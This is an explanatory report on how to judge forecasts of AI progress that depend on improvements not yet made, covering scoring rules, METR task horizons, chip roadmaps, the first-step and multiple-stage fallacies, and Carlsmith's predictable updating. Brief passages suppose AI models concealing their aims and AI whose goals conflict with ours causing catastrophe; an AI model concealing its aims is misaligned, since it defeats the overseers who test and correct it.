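# How to weigh forecasts of AI progress that depend on improvements not yet made

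## What a forecast of AI progress rests on

AI forecasts estimate what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do and when, and researchers, companies, governments and investors use them to plan. Forecasters survey experts, pool many people's guesses on public platforms, project the growth of computing power, or extend measured trends. Some forecasts follow fairly directly from what systems do today. Many also assume that a trend will continue, that someone will find a missing technique, or that AI systems will speed up AI research. An *anticipated improvement* is a gain that a forecast depends on but that nobody has yet observed. *Current evidence* is whatever people have measured or observed by the date of the forecast, including past rates of change. A single published prediction of a date usually relies on both, so the first step in weighing it is to separate them.

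### Probabilities, dates and scores

A forecast is either a probability that a stated event happens by a stated date, or a date with an interval around it ("2031, with an 80% chance of falling between 2028 and 2040"). It resolves when someone settles it as right or wrong by a rule fixed in advance. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, written for a website where the public makes forecasts, require the title and wording of a question to match its resolution conditions. Wording can move an answer a long way. A 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labor", a gap of 69 years between two targets that sound alike. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, discuss this gap among other framing effects. (Language models drafted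 most of that RAND report and human researchers checked it.)

A single probability forecast is hard to judge. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, 70% may still have been the right number. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of meteorologists, therefore recommends judging probability forecasts in sets. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. In an early check of 85 rain forecasts, it rained only half the time when forecasters had put the chance at 80% or more.

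That check comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, which also introduced the score that now carries his name. For yes-or-no events the usual modern form is

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Zero is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier's own version added up the errors for both outcomes, so it ran from 0 to 2.) Suppose a forecaster gives three events 90%, 70% and 60%, and the first two happen. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.09 and 0.36, and the score is 0.46 / 3, or about 0.15. Someone who answered 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. That lazy answer is a *baseline*, a simple forecast that a better method must beat. "No change" and "the past average" are the baselines meteorologists use most. Three questions are far too few to establish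 skill, of course.

The Brier score squares the error so that forecasters expect to do best by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* considers and rejects a simpler rule, under which the score is the probability given to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who believes an event is 80% likely would then expect 0.68 points from saying so and 0.80 from claiming certainty, so she would do better to exaggerate. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is 0.16 for the honest answer and 0.20 for the exaggerated one. Statisticians call a rule that rewards honesty in this way *proper*.

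### What the forecasts measure

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, scored so that people can compare AI models. Benchmarks become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a test of expert-level knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. After that, the leading models all scored in the high 80s, and the test could hardly separate them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that a benchmark usually stays useful for one to three years. Forecasts that look further ahead need another measure, and two are widely used.

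One measure of AI progress rates the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests AI systems. METR calls the measure the time horizon. This report calls it the *task horizon* to avoid confusion with the *forecast horizon*, the time between making a forecast and the date it is about. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. For most of the tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to do the work and averages the times of their successful attempts. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates or times from quality-assurance tests. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task. The 50% task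 horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it crosses 80%.

A model's time horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone, and models usually finish much faster than people. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The estimates are also imprecise. In a note on the method's limits, METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR adds that most of the longer tasks have no human timings.

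The other measure is the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks, as of June 2026, into a single score for each model. Epoch AI uses a statistical fit to infer which benchmarks are harder from the results of models tested on more than one, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a ten-point gap represents the same difference in capability anywhere on the scale. When Epoch launched the index, a five-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of the task horizon.

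The steps may not be equal. The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not the same amount of "smarter" as the step from 85 to 100, because modelling assumptions set the intervals. It adds that the speed-up both measures showed in 2024 may be a shared artefact. This objection does little to weaken a claim that one model is stronger than another, but it is a real problem for a claim that progress has accelerated, because that claim depends entirely on the spacing between scores.

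### Five kinds of premise

The premises of AI forecasts fall into five kinds. The examples are made up.

| Premise | A forecast that needs it |
|---|---|
| A capability already observed | Models write short, well-specified programs today, so more firms will use them for that next year. |
| A measured trend that continues | Task horizons have kept doubling, so they will reach a working month by 2029. |
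| A named improvement still to be made | Once models have reliable long-term memory, they will run projects that last for weeks. |
| An unnamed breakthrough | Somebody will find what present methods lack, and human-level AI will follow by 2040. |
| A feedback process | AI systems will take over most AI research, and a decade of progress will fit into two years. |

A forecast based on a capability already observed in a model does not depend on improvements not yet made. The best evidence for the capability is repeated success, especially on new tasks that could not have been in the model's training data. Signs that a score came from exposure to the test weaken that evidence. For example, Sarma and colleagues cite a finding that GPT-4 could correctly guess missing answer options in MMLU 57% of the time.

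When a forecast extrapolates a trend, evidence for the past rate is available now, but the trend's continuation is an assumption. A long record supports that assumption, especially if it spans several orders of magnitude, and so do independent series that agree. A slowdown larger than the measurement error would count against it. No record can rule out a future slowdown, because the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth. METR declines to fit such a curve to its data because, with only the early part available, small differences in the data produce very different estimates of where growth levels off.

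A named improvement is useful because people can build a test for it before it exists. Long-term memory is an example. A 2025 framework by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, described by Sarma and colleagues, scores models against a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. GPT-5 scored 57% overall, and long-term memory was among the critical deficits of current systems. A forecast that depends on better memory would gain support if memory scores rose from one generation of models to the next, and lose support if they stayed flat while all the other scores improved.

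There is much less evidence about breakthroughs that nobody can name, though history gives some reason to expect surprises. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, recalls that an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne made automation depend on a programmer's ability to write down rules for every contingency, and that deep learning overturned this within a decade. A 2016 table of what AI could and could not do included neither programming nor mathematics. Erdil concludes that extrapolation suits tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, and that for other tasks it is better to reason from how hard they are, with the human brain as proof that a solution exists.

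Erdil also estimates that the computation needed to discover algorithms as good as the brain's lies between what the field has already used (at most about 10³⁰ operations) and 10⁴⁵, an upper limit he derives from evolution. He spreads the probability evenly over those 15 powers of ten. If the computation used grows a thousandfold by 2030, it will cover three of the 15, which gives about a 20% chance of discovering the algorithms by then. He halves this to allow for doubt about the model, though he thinks the true figure is higher because developers can trade one kind of computation for another. The result depends mostly on the even spread, which is not based on any measurement and which Erdil offers as a conservative way to handle ignorance.

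The share of AI research that AI systems carry out is rising, but that share measures an input to research, while a forecast based on a feedback process is about the output. Sarma and colleagues point out that more automation may be needed just to keep up the present pace. Better evidence of feedback would be a faster pace of progress, with the part due to AI separated from the part due to more money and chips. Most of the data that could show this is internal to AI companies.

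### One date taken apart

In a hypothetical case, a model completes 4-hour tasks half the time, and the length of task it can complete half the time doubles every 4 months. Reaching 40-hour tasks, a full working week, requires a tenfold increase. Since log₂ 10 is about 3.3, that takes about 3.3 doublings, or 13 months.

The sum is correct, but it assumes a fixed doubling time and an accurate starting point. Kwa and colleagues found that task horizons have doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster from 2024. At seven months each, the same 3.3 doublings take 23 months. Error bars on task horizons have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. If the true figure today is 8 hours, the date is 9 months away, and if it is 2 hours, 17 months. Each doubling might also take less time than the last, and forecasts are very sensitive to that. According to METR, the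 one parameter that governs this effect in a model by the AI Futures group can move the arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

The date also assumes that new techniques keep coming. Horizons grew because people kept finding better ways to train and run models, including letting them compute for longer before they answer, and the next 3.3 doublings need more such discoveries. The trend line doesn't show these causes, but a forecaster who says she is "only extrapolating" it still relies on both the named and unnamed improvements in the table.

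A forecast also depends on how closely test tasks resemble real work. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other fields, including self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, where horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Even within software, a 40-hour test task is closer to a week's work for a newly hired contractor than for an experienced employee. A 50% success rate is also too low for some work, which is worth handing over only at 98% or better.

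Finally, the date assumes that nothing slows development. Sarma and colleagues list what could: a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash, or regulation. METR also warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so unless someone builds longer tasks, there may be no good way to check the forecast when its date arrives.

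### Capability, impact and safety

The invented forecast is about *capability*, meaning what a system can do under test. A forecast of *impact* is about what happens to jobs, output or security once people use the system. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it starts to have measurable effects on society. A researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 can therefore both be right. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, so a lag that long is not inevitable, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than reorganising a factory.

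Forecasts of AI's impact also depend on assumptions about cost and adoption. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would add about 0.7% to economic output over ten years. In Erdil's reconstruction, Acemoglu starts with the 20% of American tasks (by wages) that language models could affect, keeps the 23% of those worth automating, and applies a cost saving of about 15%. Every input describes the technology as it stood at the time. Erdil objects that the calculation leaves out tasks that AI cannot do at all today but should learn over those ten years. An impact forecast that looks cautious can therefore depend on a strong assumption about capability, in this case that AI will gain few new abilities.

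A forecast of *safety* is about whether methods for keeping AI systems within intended bounds will work, for instance that by 2029 developers will have a test that reliably detects a model concealing its aims. The three stages of Sarma and colleagues don't include this kind of forecast. It differs from the other two kinds because its date means little alone, since a method protects people only if it is ready before the systems that need it. A 60% chance of a working test by 2029 is reassuring if those systems arrive in 2035 but alarming if they arrive in 2027. The five kinds of premise apply here too, but two are easy to confuse. If a method works on today's models, that is an observed capability, whereas the claim that it will also work on stronger models is an anticipated improvement.

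## Whether an improvement nobody has made yet can count as evidence

Most AI forecasts that look more than a year or two ahead depend on at least one discovery nobody has made yet. The philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that such discoveries cannot be forecast. If they are right, it is hard to see how an anticipated improvement could be evidence for the date a forecast gives.

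### Popper's argument and MacIntyre's wheel

Popper set out his argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), a book against theories that claim to predict the course of history. Its core has three steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

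The argument depends mostly on step 2, the claim that we cannot predict the future growth of our knowledge. Popper's reason is that if we knew today what we will discover only tomorrow, we would already have discovered it. He also argued more formally that no predictor, whether a scientist or a calculating machine, can work out its own future results before it reaches them. He limited the conclusion to developments that depend on new knowledge, and economists may still predict what will happen under stated conditions.

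MacIntyre gave the argument its best-known example in *After Virtue* (1981). Somebody in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. Asked what a wheel is, he describes a rim, spokes, a hub and an axle. By describing it he has invented it, so he can no longer predict its invention. MacIntyre applies this only to inventions that need a radically new concept.

Both arguments are convincing about the *content* of a discovery. But a forecaster can sometimes predict how much knowledge will grow, or its effect on something measurable, without knowing the content. A patent office can estimate how many applications it will receive next year without knowing what any of them will describe. Similarly, MacIntyre's Stone Age forecaster could have said that people would find an easier way to move heavy loads, without saying how it would work. Most AI forecasts, such as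 "Models will complete week-long tasks by 2028," also leave open which technique will make the result possible.

This reply shows that such forecasts are possible, but not that they are any good. How predictable improvement is depends on the field. The computer chip industry kept unusually good records of its attempts to predict its own improvement.

### What the chip roadmaps got right

From 1992 the American Semiconductor Industry Association published tables of what chipmakers would need to achieve over the following 15 years. Industry bodies in Europe, Japan, Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and the tables became the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS). The tables were meant to keep chipmakers and their suppliers on course with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. For the 2001 edition, 839 experts volunteered their time.

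The tables used colour to show how much the industry knew about reaching each number. Burggraaf (2000), in *1999 ITRS*, gives the 1999 key: white for "solutions exist", yellow for "solutions being pursued" and red for "no known solutions". By 2001, yellow meant that a manufacturable solution was known, and white meant that engineers were already optimising it. People called the mass of red cells in the tables' later years the "Red Brick Wall". The 1999 edition placed the wall at 2005. Two years later, the experts thought the industry could reach it as early as 2003 because progress had sped up.

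In the 2001 ITRS, red covered both values that the experts expected to reach eventually, perhaps late, and values they agreed nobody would ever reach, so it did not stand for a probability. The experts warned readers not to treat every number as "on the road to sure implementation". The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2003) went further and said that red numbers were only warnings, not targets. It also added a category for problems that manufacturers could work around for the time being.

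Four expectations from the 2001 edition had these outcomes:

| Expectation in 2001 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Lines on memory chips with a half-pitch of 22 nanometres (nm) in 2016 | About a year late |
| A new insulating material in transistors by about 2005 | Arrived in 2007 |
| Processors running at 28.8 GHz in 2016 | Never came close |
| Volume production on 450 mm silicon wafers in 2013 | Still 300 mm in 2016 |

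All four dates fall after the wall begins. Some cells after that point may still have been white or yellow, so the table tests the period the experts warned about, not individual red cells.

The *half-pitch* is half the distance between neighbouring lines on a chip. It was 130 nm in 2001, so the target for 2016 meant shrinking it about sixfold. *The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2.0* (2015) gives 24 nm for 2015 and 22 nm for 2017. The 2017 figure was still a forecast, but a miss of about a year over 15 years is very good.

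Forecasts of the method did much worse. Chipmakers print these lines with ultraviolet light, and in 2000 many expected to need a different technology soon. Paolo Gargini, who chaired the roadmap committee, told Burggraaf that if optical printing kept surprising people, its replacement might not arrive until 2008 or even 2011. Chipmakers kept using light with a wavelength of 193 nm and printed fine layers in several passes. The next technology, extreme ultraviolet light, had been in high-volume production for only a little over a year when IRDS (2021), the roadmap's successor, described it. The industry was therefore nearly right about the size but off by roughly a decade on the technique, as the reply to Popper would lead us to expect.

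The new insulating material shows that experts can sometimes name an improvement before anyone can make it. As the insulating layer in transistors became thinner, current leaked through it. The 1999 roadmap said the industry would have to replace both this layer and the electrode on top of it, which dated from the 1960s. The online retrospective *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* concludes that the leakage was easy to foresee but that finding a working material took years of tinkering. The experts also expected transistors with new shapes, including the fin-shaped FinFET, by about 2007. *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* (Kahng, 2013) dates their use by contract manufacturers from the 16 nm generation, so they were years late. *Semiconductor industry now "barely in the 18 nm generation" according to IEEE* (Frazzoli, 2020) still counts the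 insulating material and the new transistor shapes among the roadmap's successes, because it had predicted them as early as 1998.

The forecast for clock speed, the number of cycles a processor runs each second, was the big failure. The 2001 tables showed it rising from 1.7 GHz to 28.8 GHz in 15 years. In 2007 the roadmap's design group cut the growth rate to 8% a year from a base of 4.7 GHz, which would have given about 9.4 GHz in 2016. By 2013 Kahng thought 4% a year more likely. Chips were already producing as much heat as computer makers could remove at a reasonable cost. Smaller transistors had once run at lower voltages, which kept the heat down, but leakage made it hard to lower the voltage any further.

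Kahng also explains why the 2007 figure wasn't lower, even though clock speeds were already visibly flattening. The group felt that a forecast of no growth would discourage innovation that other products needed. Similarly, the 2001 edition said that its main targets came partly from a business strategy of keeping up the historical pace, to balance working groups that tended to be cautious. These numbers are a poor record of what the experts privately believed. The same pressure may have helped the half-pitch forecast come true, because research funders and suppliers used the roadmap to decide what to work on. A forecast of AI progress doesn't have that help unless an industry has been organised around it.

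Wafers, the silicon discs from which manufacturers cut chips, also did not get larger as expected. The 2001 edition had already called it "far from clear" whether existing methods could make 450 mm wafers at a reasonable cost. *Looking to the Future*, a press review of the last ITRS, says chips were still cut from 300 mm wafers in 2016.

The names of chip generations can also hide a slowdown. Frazzoli reports that what the industry called its 5 nm generation in 2020 was an 18 nm generation by the IEEE's definition. A forecaster who extrapolated from the names would have thought progress was much faster than it was.

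The chip record suggests that an improvement nobody has made is not evidence, but that past improvements in the same quantity are. That evidence is stronger when the next gain could come from several places. Chipmakers could keep reducing half-pitch when a new light source was late, for example, by using the old one and printing in more passes. Most of the ways to raise clock speed, however, also produced more heat. A statistical error band can show how much a trend has varied, but it may miss a limit that the trend has not yet reached.

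### The first-step fallacy

A forecaster can also measure progress correctly and still be wrong about where it leads. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called one version of this mistake the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that AI research has been on a single path to real intelligence from the start, so that every improvement brings the goal closer. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree had made progress towards landing on the moon.

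The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the argument in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and OpenAI's GPT-3 as steps towards general intelligence. In her view, success at a narrow task makes people assume that the whole field has advanced by the same amount. Like Dreyfus, she thinks common sense is the obstacle that repeatedly surprises researchers.

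Mitchell also warned about the words researchers use. A summary of her talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021) gives the example of a program that extracts information from text. People may naturally say that the program is "reading", then assume that it does something close to what they do when they read. A test with "reading" in its name can lead people to the same assumption, so a high score may look like more progress than it is.

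One reply to the fallacy is that early success can be evidence without being proof. Its value depends on how likely the same success would have been if the method were a dead end. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that present methods lead to human-level AI. A model then passes a test that it had a 90% chance of passing if they do and a 60% chance if they don't. By Bayes' rule, her 20% becomes

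(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6) = 0.18 / 0.66, or about 27%.

If a dead-end method had only a 10% chance of passing, the same result would bring her estimate to about 69%. The monkey would have climbed the tree whether or not trees led to the moon, so its climb is no evidence that they do. The most useful tests are therefore those that a system without the missing ability would probably fail, such as tasks unlike anything in its training data.

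A second reply is that models kept improving. Three years after GPT-3, GPT-4 scored about twice as high on the MMLU test, so GPT-3, one of Mitchell's own examples, was at least a step towards something much better. Erdil adds that many current arguments about the built-in limits of generative AI would have led to poor predictions in 2016. Both points count against anyone who expected progress to stop early. They don't show that the path leads to general intelligence, because a monkey that climbs taller and taller trees also keeps setting height records. Dreyfus and Mitchell's claim can be tested too, since they name common sense as the obstacle. If models did well on new and varied tests of common sense, and kept doing well when researchers changed the tests, the objection would be much weaker.

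### "The worst AI we will ever use"

People often say that today's AI is the worst we will ever use. This is very likely true of the best system available. Developers can keep a model once they have trained it, so the best model in existence tomorrow should be at least as good as today's. It is less certain for any particular user, because a company can withdraw a model, raise its price or restrict what it will do.

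The claim is a good answer to someone who says that AI can't do a job today and so never will. It also counts against impact forecasts that hold AI's abilities fixed for a decade. But we can't infer from it how fast AI will improve, or on which tasks. For example, a score that goes from 50% to 60%, then to 65% and 67.5%, with each gain half the last, rises for ever but never reaches 70%. In 2001 a computer buyer could have said with equal confidence, and correctly, that no future top model would be slower than the fastest processor then on sale, but the 28.8 GHz processor never arrived.

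"Worst" is also ambiguous. A later model may be better at both writing software and breaking into computers, and the claim gives no reason to expect it to be safer.

### When to extrapolate and when to reason from theory

Erdil's rule is to extrapolate for tasks that AI can already partly do, and to reason from a task's difficulty for the rest. He illustrates each method with an early forecast of human-level AI. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson extrapolated from AI experts' estimates of how far the field had come in 20 years, and got a date a century or more away. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil reasoned from difficulty. He estimated that the brain performs about 10¹⁶ operations a second and used Moore's law to arrive at 2029. Neither date has come yet, so we can't use these forecasts to settle which method is better.

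Erdil's own version of the theoretical argument asks what would be enough to match a brain. He lists four things:

- about 10¹⁵ operations a second to run the system
- about 10²⁴ operations to train it, which is that rate kept up for the billion seconds or so in a person's first 30 years
- as much data as a person takes in over that time
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which should take up far less than 100 megabytes because the genome has to contain it.

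He thinks developers already have the first three for most tasks but lack the algorithm. His 10% figure for 2030 is the chance that someone finds it by then.

AI could already do some software writing, and METR had found that task horizons doubled about every seven months. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes when OpenAI released it in August 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about three and a half months later. Doubling every seven months would have put its horizon at roughly 3 hours 14 minutes. METR estimated 4 hours 49 minutes. The extrapolation was too low but well inside METR's wide margin of error. This is a weak test, since doubling every four months would also have passed. Still, the extrapolation gave a checkable prediction of the right order of magnitude.

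AI could hardly write programs in 2016, so there was no useful series of scores to extend. Theory was a better guide, at least to the order in which skills would arrive. Researchers have noted since the 1980s that machines struggle with things people find effortless, such as seeing and moving, and do better at some things people find hard, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox. Erdil's explanation is that the brain has very efficient algorithms for perception and movement but not for recent activities such as science. He expects AI to reach human level first at tasks where the brain lacks such algorithms and AI has plenty of data, which describes programming but not driving. Consistent with this, METR later found that self-driving was improving more slowly than software, at about 0.6 doublings a year, and that task horizons were far shorter for operating a computer by looking at its screen.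 Erdil was writing in 2025, when much of this was already known, but the paradox is much older. Even so, nobody in 2016 could have used theory to predict the year in which models would start to write useful programs.

The two examples support Erdil's division, but clock speed shows that it is incomplete. Processors had been getting faster for decades, so his rule favored extrapolation, which failed badly. The theory behind the trend had contained a warning. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?* points out that the 1974 paper by Robert Dennard and colleagues, which explained why smaller transistors worked so well, also said that one kind of leakage would not shrink with them. The roadmap's design group did not add heat to its list of limits on clock speed until 2007. Forecasters who extend a trend in AI likewise need theory to work out what the trend consumes, such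 as computing power, data and money, and how long the supply can keep growing.

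## How to discount a forecast for what it assumes

A forecast that depends on an improvement nobody has made deserves a lower probability, or a later date, than it would if the improvement already existed. That reduction is the *discount*. Its size depends on how likely the improvement is, how much it would help, and whether the capability could arrive without it. Write C for the capability arriving by a stated date and I for the improvement arriving in time. Then

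P(C) = P(I) × P(C | I) + P(not I) × P(C | not I)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose a forecaster gives reliable long-term memory a 70% chance by 2029. With it, she thinks models have an 80% chance of running month-long projects by then, and without it 15%. Her forecast should be 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.15, or about 60%.

The 80% is a *conditional forecast*, which covers only the case where memory arrives. Forecasters who quote it as their answer have not discounted it. Those who stop after the first product get 56%, which assumes that memory is the only way. The gap is small here, but it grows when an improvement is unlikely or other methods could do the same job.

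### When a forecast needs several improvements

Now suppose the forecast needs three improvements, each with a 70% chance. If they are independent, all three arrive with probability 0.7³, or 34%.

They may instead share a cause, such as funding. Say there is an even chance that funding stays high. If it does, each improvement has a 95% chance, and if it doesn't, 45%. Each still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now

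0.5 × 0.95³ + 0.5 × 0.45³ = 0.429 + 0.046, or about 47%.

The figure is higher because one success is evidence of good funding, which makes the others more likely. Once one improvement has arrived, the chance of another rises from 70% to 79%, and once two have arrived, the chance of the last is 86%. If the capability has an 80% chance with all three improvements and 15% otherwise, the forecast is 37% when the improvements are independent and 46% when they all depend on the same funding.

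Nate Silver's forecast of the 2016 Republican primary shows how this can go wrong. In August 2015, the statistician gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the nomination, based on six stages that Trump had to survive with about a 50% chance at each. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, called this a clear example of an error he had already warned about. As van Gelder (2016) explains the criticism in *The multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem*, Silver should have asked how likely Trump was to pass each stage *given* that he had passed the earlier ones. A candidate who has survived five stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start.

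That doesn't prove the 2% was unreasonable. *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, an article on the AI Alignment Forum, grants that a low figure might have been fair in advance, since Trump's nomination surprised many people. It criticizes the later steps, because Silver's numbers imply that even after passing four stages, Trump would have had at most a 50% chance at each remaining one.

Yudkowsky's other complaint is that people avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough stages. Ten steps that each have a 99% chance, given the ones before, will all succeed about 90% of the time. A cautious forecaster who writes 90% for each gets 35%. Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so Yudkowsky goes too far when he recommends, in a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, giving up this style of reasoning altogether. People may also make the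 opposite mistake, and van Gelder discusses the claim that they fail to multiply when events are independent. A plan that depends on ten independent parts, each 90% likely to work, has only a 35% chance of success.

A forecaster can multiply the probabilities of the steps if she estimates each one on the assumption that the earlier steps succeeded. She should also leave out any step that isn't necessary for the capability. Many supposed requirements in AI forecasts are only the most obvious way to get there. Chipmakers, for example, managed for years without the new light source they had seemed to need.

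Other routes raise the overall chance of success. If the three independent improvements offer a 34% chance and a separate method offers 25%, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − 0.66 × 0.75, or about 51%. But *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that a long list of routes can inflate a forecast, just as a long list of steps can shrink it. Ten independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 65% chance of at least one success. If all ten would fail for the same reason, such as a shortage of computing power, the chance may be little more than 10%.

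### Counting an improvement twice

A forecast that extends a trend already assumes further improvements, because past improvements produced the trend. Suppose a model's task horizon is 4 hours and has been doubling every seven months, so the trend puts it at 16 hours in 14 months. A forecaster who also expects a breakthrough in memory to double the horizon might raise this to 32 hours. But that breakthrough may be how the next doubling happens, in which case she has counted it twice. She should add to the trend only if she expects more or larger breakthroughs than usual.

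Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 projection of AI progress shows how hard it can be to discount a forecast for what it assumes. *The Validation Crisis* (Saks, 2026), a self-published critique of AI forecasts, reconstructs his calculation. Aschenbrenner assumed that computing power would grow by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of roughly three) each year, and that better algorithms would add about as much again. Together, these gains come to four orders of magnitude over four years. He then added one or two more for "unhobbling", meaning changes that help a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools. His central estimate was a total of about five, which he compared with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

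The bonus is legitimate if he measured the earlier jump in the same way. If unhobbling helped GPT-4 but he left it out of that measurement, some of the bonus is already in the comparison. Saks's own objection is that adding the parts treats them as independent. In practice, a company with more computing power can also run more experiments, which helps it find better algorithms.

Sceptics can also double count obstacles. Past growth happened despite failed experiments, chip shortages and methods that stopped working, so the trend already reflects them. A forecaster who extends the trend and then subtracts something for "the usual obstacles" needs a reason to think the coming ones will be worse than those in the past.

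### Carlsmith on predictable changes of mind

A forecaster may also plan to wait for new evidence before raising her forecast. For example, she might give AI a 10% chance of completing month-long projects by 2029, but know she would say 40% if the next models had good memory. If she thinks good memory is 50% likely, her forecast should already be at least 20%, because that possibility alone contributes half of 40%. Her present probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. This is the formula at the start of the section, with new evidence in place of the improvement.

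The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this idea to the risk of catastrophe in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). He had noticed that people became much more worried about AI when a new model such as GPT-4 came out, even if they had expected models to improve. He wrote that his own "gut" had done the same. He had believed in the abstract that language models would get better quickly, but was still surprised when he used one.

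Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Someone thinks it has an 80% chance of being "scary smart". She puts the chance of "doom" (his shorthand for an existential catastrophe caused by AI whose aims conflict with ours) at 50% if GPT-6 is scary smart and 10% if it isn't. Her overall chance of doom should be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 42%.

From a distance, though, the danger feels unreal, so she may say 20% instead of 50% and arrive at 18%. When GPT-6 turns out to be scary smart, she jumps to 50%. Carlsmith points out that someone could exploit this inconsistency. Today she would agree to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart. She expects the ticket to be worth $20 to her at that point. When the time comes, she values it at $50 and has to sell it for $30. (He sets aside the problem of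 collecting on such a bet.)

He also says that nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that her probability will later grow by a factor of x. If she is at 5% and thinks there is more than a 50% chance of later reaching 10%, the average of her possible future probabilities is above the 5% she holds now. By the same reasoning, the chance of a tenfold rise can't exceed 10%.

The limit is very strict for people who are nearly certain. Carlsmith gives the example of the philosopher David Thorstad's estimate of a 0.00002% chance of doom. Anyone with that estimate can give at most a 0.01% chance to ever seeing evidence that would raise it above 0.2%. Likewise, someone who is 99.99% sure of doom must give less than a 1% chance to ever dropping to 99%.

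Carlsmith applied the test to himself. In 2021 he put the chance of doom by 2070 at 5%, and the chance of sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. These imply about an 8% chance of doom if such systems exist, but he realised he would be more frightened than that warranted if he were actually facing them. He soon more than doubled his estimate of the chance of doom by 2070.

The direction of a change can still be predictable. Someone who is 99% sure that a candidate has won should expect tomorrow's newspaper to move her up to 100%, but this small likely rise is balanced by a 1% chance of a fall to zero. Carlsmith borrows another case from the researcher Katja Grace. A boat has an 80% chance of meeting a waterfall, and 10% of such waterfalls are deadly, so the risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, the passengers will see a sign saying so one mile down the river. Most likely they will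 see no sign and the risk will rise to 10%, though they will probably survive. Someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe could similarly expect to become more worried first and less worried later. However, the missing sign justifies a rise of only two percentage points, not a jump to 50%.

One of several objections Carlsmith raises himself is that the later reaction may be mistaken. A person with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once she is on board, but she shouldn't raise her estimate today because of it. Carlsmith calls this a judgement call, but he generally trusts his future self, who will have more data. That reason is less convincing when the new data is an impressive demonstration, because the first-step fallacy is a danger there. The forecaster should ask how much confidence the demonstration would justify, which may be less than she would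 feel.

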